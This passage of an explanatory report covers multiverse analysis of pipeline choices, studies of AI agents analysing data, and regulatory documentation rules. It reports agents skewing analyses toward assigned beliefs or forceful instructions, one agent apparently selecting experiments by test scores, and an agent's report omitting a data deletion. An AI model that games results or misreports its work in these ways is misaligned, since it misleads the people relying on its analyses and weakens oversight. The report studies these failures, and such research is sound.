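1. List the choices and, for each one, the options that somebody could defend. Write down the reason for each option.
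2. Combine the options in every possible way, and remove combinations that make no sense. For example, if one option deletes every record with a blank, there is nothing left to fill in.
3. Decide which result to record for every pipeline, such as the share of places that go to one group.
4. Run all the pipelines.
5. Plot the results to see how widely they spread and whether they fall into clusters.
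6. For each choice, compare pipelines that differ only in that choice, and work out how much the result changes on average.

The last step follows *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026). If two pipelines differ only in their target, any difference between their results must come from the target.

### A hospital with 72 pipelines

Take the hospital with 12,000 patients, 2,000 of them in outlying villages, before it has settled its record of choices. Its staff can defend these options:

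| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Target | Next year's spending; flare-ups of chronic illness |
| Exclusion rule | Keep everyone registered for a year; keep only those with a clinic visit in that year; keep only those with two visits |
| Features | Everything on file except race; clinical facts and age |
| Blank blood tests | Fill in the average; mark as "not stated" |
| Cut-off | Offer places to the 250, 300 or 350 highest scorers, since some will decline |

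That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 pipelines. The hospital has to train only 24 models, because it can apply all three cut-offs to each model's scores. For every pipeline it records the share of offers that go to village patients, who make up 16.7 per cent of all patients.

The table gives invented results for the eight pipelines that keep everyone registered for a year and make 250 offers.

| Target | Features | Average filled in | Marked "not stated" |
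|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Everything except race | 8% | 8% |
| Spending | Clinical facts and age | 11% | 12% |
| Flare-ups | Everything except race | 16% | 17% |
| Flare-ups | Clinical facts and age | 14% | 20% |

In the other 64 pipelines, requiring one clinic visit lowers the village share by 1 percentage point and requiring two lowers it by 2. Making 300 offers raises it by half a point and making 350 raises it by 1. Across all 72 pipelines, the share therefore runs from 6 to 21 per cent. Counting the pipelines in each band gives the figures for a bar chart:

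| Village share of offers | Pipelines that predict spending | Pipelines that predict flare-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to under 9% | 16 | 0 |
| 9% to under 12% | 15 | 0 |
| 12% to under 15% | 5 | 10 |
| 15% to under 18% | 0 | 16 |
| 18% to 21% | 0 | 10 |

The target clearly matters, since the two columns barely overlap. To measure its influence, the hospital compares the 36 pairs of pipelines that differ only in the target. With clinical features, blanks marked, everyone kept and 250 offers, the share is 12 per cent for spending and 20 per cent for flare-ups, a difference of 8 percentage points. For a choice with three options, the hospital takes the difference between the highest and lowest results.

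| Choice | Comparisons | Average change (points) | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 36 | 7 | 3 to 9 |
| Features | 36 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Exclusion rule | 24 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Blank blood tests | 36 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Cut-off | 24 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The medical director should spend most of her time deciding what the model should predict. Only 14 of the 72 pipelines give village patients a share at least as large as their share of the population, and all 14 predict flare-ups.

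The method for filling in missing blood tests matters as much as the exclusion rule on average, but its effect depends on the other choices. A model that predicts flare-ups from clinical facts alone relies heavily on blood tests, and a quarter of village patients have no recent one. Filling in the average result makes those patients look like everybody else and lowers the villages' score by 6 points. Averaging over all combinations can obscure effects like this, so Rewolinski and colleagues recommend also looking at the largest change when rare failures would be serious. In an artificial example with 4,096 pipelines, the choice that ranked last on average could lower accuracy by 30 percentage points in a few combinations.

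A common shortcut, fitting a regression that gives each choice one fixed effect, can miss choices that matter only in combination. In the hospital, using only clinical facts usually raises the village share but sometimes lowers it, so a regression would put the effect at 2 points instead of 3. Rewolinski and colleagues found a more extreme case in a well-known dispute about whether hurricanes with female names kill more people. The choice of whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale had almost no effect on its own, but it ranked third in influence among seven choices when its interactions with the others were included.

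A choice that hardly affects one result can still matter for another. The choice of cut-off changes the village share by only 1 point, but it determines whether 100 more patients get an offer.

### Why different targets need a common yardstick

The hospital can't rank a spending model against a flare-up model by how well each predicts its own target, because the spending model's error is in dollars and the flare-up model's is in patients. Even when both targets are yes-or-no events, the rarer one usually looks easier to predict, as write-offs did for the lender.

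Scoring both models on one of the two targets favours the model trained on that target, so it doesn't solve the problem. Each of Obermeyer and colleagues' three models, for instance, did best on the target it was trained to predict. A reviewer who scored all three on only one of those targets would have chosen that target over the others without realising it.

The village share avoids this because the hospital can count village patients the same way whatever the model predicts. But it doesn't show whether the right patients get the offers. A lottery would give the villages about 16.7 per cent of the offers. Fifteen of the 72 pipelines give them between 12 and 15 per cent. Five of those predict spending and ten predict flare-ups, and the two groups may select quite different villagers.

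The hospital therefore needs a measure of need that neither model was trained on. Nurses could visit a random sample of patients and judge how much help each one needs without seeing any scores. The hospital could then count how many of the neediest patients each pipeline selects. The visits are expensive, and the nurses' judgment is a proxy too, but the hospital can apply it equally to all 72 pipelines.

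### Fairness scores from 61,440 pipelines

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to the fairness of a predictive model. They used US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 have public health insurance. They varied nine choices, which produced 61,440 pipelines.

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether to use race and sex as features | 4 |
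| Which racial groups to keep in the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numbers | 2 |
| Exact age or age bands | 4 |
| Exact income or income bands | 4 |
| How to code ordered categories | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to split the data for training and testing | 4 |
| Cut-off | 3 |

Their fairness score is the largest gap between racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 means the largest possible gap. The pipelines' scores covered this entire range and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19).

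How the data was split accounted for 37.5 per cent of the variation in fairness, the interaction between the split and the cut-off for 31.3 per cent, and the cut-off alone for 8.1 per cent. Simson and colleagues were surprised that the split mattered so much, because few people think of it as a decision about fairness. It probably mattered because some groups are tiny. The smallest made up 0.01 per cent of the data, and when a test set contains only a handful of people from a group, one person can change that group's rate a lot. The score is the largest gap between any two groups, so part of the range from 0 to 1 may come from measurement noise rather than from how the models treat people.

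Simson and colleagues then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing it. For example, they compared either every racial group separately or White people with everyone else, and used either the full test data or only people in Los Angeles. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the original evaluation and 0, the fairest possible score, in another. They call it "fairness hacking" when someone looks for the evaluation that makes a model seem fair. A multiverse analysis should therefore also vary the method of evaluation.

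The study covers one prediction task and never varies the target, which was the most influential choice in the hospital. Its options include dropping small racial groups from the data, which Simson and colleagues discourage, so the range of scores among options that a careful team would defend may be narrower than the range it reports.

A random 1 per cent sample, about 600 pipelines, gave almost the same estimates for the most important choices as running every pipeline, but ranked the minor ones much less reliably. These estimates came from a statistical model fitted to the results. Simson and his co-authors have since shown in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* that this method can also rank choices wrongly, and they recommend comparing the pipelines directly.

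### Using agents in place of teams

Agents can now produce the many analyses of one dataset that once took 29 teams. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had agents built on four language models carry out 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the football data, an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, and American election surveys. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same specified quantity, so that they would not seem to disagree when they were answering different questions.

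The agents worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. Another asked for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis, and the last told the agent to maximize the evidence for it and said the user didn't care how. A language model then audited the full record of each run, and 3,303 runs passed.

Agents given the most forceful instructions supported the hypothesis far more often than those told it was implausible. The difference was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming experiment, with the football data in between. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The audit rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the most forceful instructions and 23 per cent of those with neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the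 gap in support but didn't close it.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that giving an agent a statement of belief can be enough to change the outcome of its analysis. The study covered four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and whether certain gut bacteria affect body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph expressing one view and 20 received the opposite view. All 160 were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of the 100 models as its final answer.

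On all four questions, the agents' answers leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. For immigration, the gap between agents given opposing beliefs was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with attitudes to welfare.

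The logs show that the two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they picked their final answers. The choice of immigration measure influenced the result most. Analyses that counted immigrants already living in a country tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find the reverse. The agents favoured whichever measure suited their assigned belief.

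The findings of the two studies seem to conflict on how much a belief matters, which may be because the amount of searching differed. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and keep one, and their agents showed almost no bias before that search began.

Both studies tested hypotheses rather than training models to make decisions about people, so applying their results to prediction is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an agent that builds a predictive model also tries many versions and keeps one. Held-out data give some protection when the agent chooses an algorithm, but not when it chooses the target, the records or the evaluation method. The melanoma pipelines that agents built for Richter and colleagues provide a little direct evidence, because their results were highly variable.

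### Who decides which options are defensible

Multiverse analysis still depends on the reviewer's judgment, because somebody has to write the list of options. Suppose the hospital's reviewer thinks spending is the only sensible target and leaves out the others. The remaining 36 pipelines give village patients between 6 and 13 per cent of the offers, so the reviewer concludes that these patients will get less than their share whatever the hospital does. A reviewer who lists two nearly identical targets will find that the choice of target hardly matters. Adding options that nobody should use makes a sound result look fragile.

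The number of pipelines that agree on a result doesn't measure how strong the evidence for it is. For example, adding a fourth exclusion rule to the hospital's list would create 24 more pipelines but no new evidence about patients.

A single pipeline has the same problem in a worse form, since its author has in effect listed only one option for every choice. A published list at least lets a critic add an option and run the analysis again. The hospital can also ask nurses, managers and patients to propose options before anyone sees the results, and give a reason for every option it rejects. Balaji and colleagues cite a proposal to have several people independently judge which options are equivalent.

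### Blind spots that agents share

Using agents to generate the options saves work, but the choices made by hundreds of agents built on one language model are not independent. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may share blind spots inherited from training data. Miao and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of the human analyses of immigration used a type of statistical model that their agents had not tried.

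Using different language models helps somewhat. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with agents from another company, the new set gave a very similar picture of which human results were unusual. But two language models trained on much of the same text can overlook the same things. For example, agents given a table of bills and diagnoses may try dozens of ways to use it without suggesting that nurses visit patients at home.

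A wide spread in the agents' results is therefore better evidence than a narrow one. If defensible pipelines give different results, the choice between them matters, whoever proposed them. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the agents may have missed the option that would have changed the result.

### Picking the convenient result

Selective reporting means running many analyses and presenting only the one that suits you. Researchers did this long before AI, but each extra analysis took time and skill. In Miao and colleagues' study, an agent fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

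A manager who wants the hospital to look generous to the villages could run all 72 pipelines and report only the one that gives them 21 per cent of the offers. The report could describe every step accurately, so comparing it with the code would reveal nothing wrong. Reviewers of the agents' opposing answers faced a similar difficulty. A language model found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86 per cent). In a sample of 40, a majority of the human reviewers passed 31 (78 per cent), although they often disagreed. They saw a summary of each final analysis and none of the discarded ones.

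Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an analysis made by AI should report the spread of results and disclose the exact prompts. Miao and colleagues propose a number, the *m*-value, that shows how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that could have been reported:

*m* is twice the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, or twice the share with a result at or above it, whichever is smaller.

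Only one of the hospital's 72 pipelines gives the villages 21 per cent, so the manager's result has an *m*-value of 2 × 1/72, or about 0.03. A result from the middle of the range would have a value close to 1.

Miao and colleagues compared human researchers' analyses of immigration with 4,392 produced by agents. Of the human analyses, 13.5 per cent had an *m*-value below 0.05, whereas about 5 per cent would be expected if the human results were typical of the agents'. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that the human researchers used sound methods that the agents rarely tried.

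A low *m*-value is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove cheating. The pipeline in the hospital's record predicts flare-ups from clinical facts, keeps everyone registered for a year, marks missing values and makes 250 offers, 20 per cent of them to the villages. Only four of the 72 pipelines give the villages that much, so its *m*-value is about 0.11. The result is unusual because the hospital deliberately chose options that help people who struggle to get care. The hospital can show that it wrote down its reasons before it saw any results.

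Logs can provide similar evidence, because an agent can record every analysis it tries. But someone can run agents privately, delete the logs and submit one clean run. A reviewer with access to the data can then generate a new set of analyses for comparison. This cost Miao and colleagues about $100 for the immigration question. Outsiders usually can't do this with hospital or loan records, because they can't access them.

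## What regulators require to be recorded and reviewed

Regulators can demand records that other outsiders never see. Three sets of rules cover choices like the lender's and the hospital's. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. American bank supervisors publish guidance on managing the risks of models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, has drafted guidance on devices that use AI. Only the AI Act is binding, and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

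| | EU AI Act | US bank guidance | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What the data should measure, what the system optimises for, and why | Modelling choices and assumptions in general | How the company established each patient's true condition, and how uncertain that is |
| Exclusions and missing values | How the company selected and cleaned the data | Data selection | Inclusion and exclusion criteria; treatment of missing data |
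| Comparison of groups | Possible biases in the data | Not mentioned | Results for relevant groups, such as those defined by sex, age or race |
| Cut-off | Design choices in general | Modelling choices in general | How the company set any threshold |
| Who keeps the record | The provider | The bank | The manufacturer |
| Who can inspect it | National authorities | Bank supervisors | FDA reviewers |
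| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | None, and still a draft |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops or commissions a high-risk system and puts it into use under its own name. A lender that builds its own scoring model is therefore a provider. High-risk uses include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

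Article 10, on data, requires providers to have procedures that cover design choices, the origin of the data, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. One such assumption is that medical spending measures medical need.

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data. A lender that counts 90 days of arrears in the first year as failure to repay would have to record that definition and explain why it chose it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

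Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, and disregard or stop it. Green found that people do this kind of oversight badly, and oversight during use comes too late to correct a badly chosen target.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

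Older systems have longer to comply. If a private lender starts using a model in November 2027, the duties will not apply to that model until the lender significantly changes its design. Switching to a different target would presumably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer loans would. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

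National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can inspect the documentation. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documents through these authorities, which must request them from the company if necessary. Applicants who are refused have no right to see the documents.

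The amendment also affects how a team can check for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on race and health. The European Union now allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must record why they needed the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. A team that keeps data on race in a separate file to compare groups would need to record its reason.

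### American bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance American banks had followed for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that model development is "not purely a technical exercise" because the developer's judgment affects the design, inputs, assumptions and method. It recommends starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose. It also says validators should assess and document the model's design, including key modelling choices, qualitative judgments and the selection of data. The guidance doesn't name the target or the exclusion criteria, but this wording is broad enough to cover both.

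The guidance is most useful on who should review models. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who reads an agent's code the night before launch probably lacks the standing to get faults fixed, even if they have the expertise to find them.

The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its two sentences on documentation concern continuity and keeping track of recommendations, whereas SR 11-7 had called for enough detail for somebody unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked.

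The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Harm to a refused applicant therefore counts as model risk only if it costs somebody money, and the text does not mention discrimination. Separate fair lending laws still apply, including those that give lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models. But in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, along with an appendix on safety and compliance issues in credit scoring.

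Banks remain responsible for models they buy. The Federal Reserve recognises that a seller may withhold the code, data or method, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and to monitor its results. The bank should also document and justify any customisation.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance still applies to ordinary statistical models and other kinds of AI. It covers a credit model built with AutoML, but the regulators do not address an ordinary credit model built by an agent. The guidance probably covers that model but not the agent, since it defines a model by what it does rather than by who wrote it. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope. The American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*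 criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to deal with agentic AI themselves.

The regulators may return to the subject. In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators had signalled closer scrutiny, but that such a request imposes no new rules.

### FDA guidance on medical devices

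The FDA pays the closest attention to the target. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what a manufacturer should submit when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. Finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

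The "reference standard" is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, and the manufacturer may use it to train the model, to test it or both. The FDA wants to know how the manufacturer established it, how uncertain it is, and what happened to cases with unclear or missing results. If doctors' opinions provide the standard, the manufacturer should also report:

- how many doctors took part and what qualifications they had
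- what information they saw, and what they could not see
- the rules they used for grading cases
- how the manufacturer settled disagreements
- how much the doctors' judgments varied.

Answers to these questions would have revealed the pathologists' disagreements in the 1990 dioxin study. The draft also suggests that devices measuring something poorly defined may need evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. A regulator would then check proxies as the social scientists do.

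Manufacturers should also describe their exclusion criteria and how they handled missing data. The FDA accepts that removing incomplete records may improve training, but it says manufacturers should process test data only in ways that match what the device will do in practice, and justify any exclusions on that basis. For example, it is hard to justify removing every patient with no recent blood test from the test data if doctors will use the device on such patients.

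The draft recommends explaining how the test data represent the device's intended patients, and reporting results for separate groups, because good overall results can hide poor results in one group. Data from a single site are generally not enough, and the FDA suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Test data should usually come from different sites than the training data, and developers should have no access to the test data. This restriction matters for agents because one system that Luo and colleagues tested appeared to pick its best experiment by looking at test scores.

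The manufacturer should also explain how it selected features and set thresholds, in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. They concern applications to sell a device, so a hospital that builds a model to allocate its own nursing places may never have to submit such an application.

### When an agent chose the target and the exclusions

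The agent's script for the lender used a 90-day target and deleted loans with no recorded income without reporting the deletion. Suppose the lender puts the model into use in Europe in 2028, and an authority asks the lender to explain these choices.

The lender has to answer for the agent's choices because it is the provider, and the AI Act makes no exception for choices made by a tool. "The agent chose 90 days" is not an adequate reason, because it does not explain why. An adequate reason might be that few of the lender's borrowers recover after falling 90 days behind, provided that someone had checked this. The deletion is a harder problem because the lender may not know about it. If staff write the technical documentation from the agent's report, which omits the deletion, the documentation will not accurately describe how the lender cleaned its data.

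The agent's supplier may have to help the provider of a high-risk system comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment rewrote the rule on companies that supply tools or services "used or integrated in" such a system. They must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model, so AutoGluon's suppliers would be exempt, but a commercial agent's might not be. A supplier could argue that a tool that only wrote the code is not "used in" the finished system. The supplier can explain how its agent works, but not why the lender preferred 90 days to a written-off debt.

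The Federal Reserve treats each bank as ultimately responsible for managing its models, so an American bank with the same script would also be responsible for it. A validator who found that nobody could explain the choice of target would have good grounds to reject the model. But the bank would not break any rule merely by failing to write down a reason for that choice.

Suppose an agent builds a model for a medical device that predicts which kidney patients will get worse. It uses hospital admission within a year as the reference standard and deletes patients with missing laboratory results. The manufacturer has to submit the application to the FDA and defend both choices. Before the device goes on sale, a reviewer can ask for evidence of how well admissions reflect worsening disease and whether the device works for patients with missing results. Saying that the agent made the choices would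 not provide that evidence, so the manufacturer has a strong incentive to find out what the agent did.

The regulators' current work on generative AI may not settle these questions. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI, but a conventional model built by an agent contains no generative AI.

This section interprets the texts themselves, not rulings on them. The European duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody has yet tested whether "the tool chose it" works as a defence against them.

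### Paperwork without scrutiny

Critics often say that documentation duties lead companies to produce documents that nobody scrutinizes. Agents make this more likely, because they can write a plausible reason for any choice afterwards. A lender could ask an agent to fill in every heading in Annex IV, and the result might look better than an honest record that admits to a rushed decision.

The risk depends partly on who reads the documents before anyone uses the model. FDA reviewers read them for medical devices that need the agency's approval. The EU's AI Act currently provides for outside assessors for only one of the uses listed in its Annex III, biometric systems such as face recognition. A lender therefore assesses its own credit model, and an authority may not read the documents until something goes wrong. An American bank relies on its own validators, whose independence the guidance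 recommends but doesn't require.

There is little direct evidence either way. The duties for high-risk systems have not started, so there is no enforcement record, and American supervisors have said they will not criticise banks just for departing from their guidance. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Nearly all the model cards that Kadasi and colleagues examined left out bias and limitations, but those cards were voluntary. Lending is a closer comparison because discrimination law already applies to it, yet one firm described in *The Fair Lending Model* often did not test its ordinary credit models.

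A document can be useful later even if nobody reads it at first. If an equality body investigates a lender, it can check the lender's written reason for choosing the prediction target against the code and the data. Without a written reason, the lender can invent one to suit the complaint. Having to give a reason may also lead someone to notice that there isn't one, but only if a person tries to write it.

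An inspector can guard against invented reasons by checking when they were written, because a record of choices dated before training is better evidence than an explanation written after the results came in. The inspector can also pick one choice from the file, such as the 90-day definition, and ask the lender to rerun the model with another defensible option. If the lender can't say who would gain or lose from the change, it probably never considered the question.
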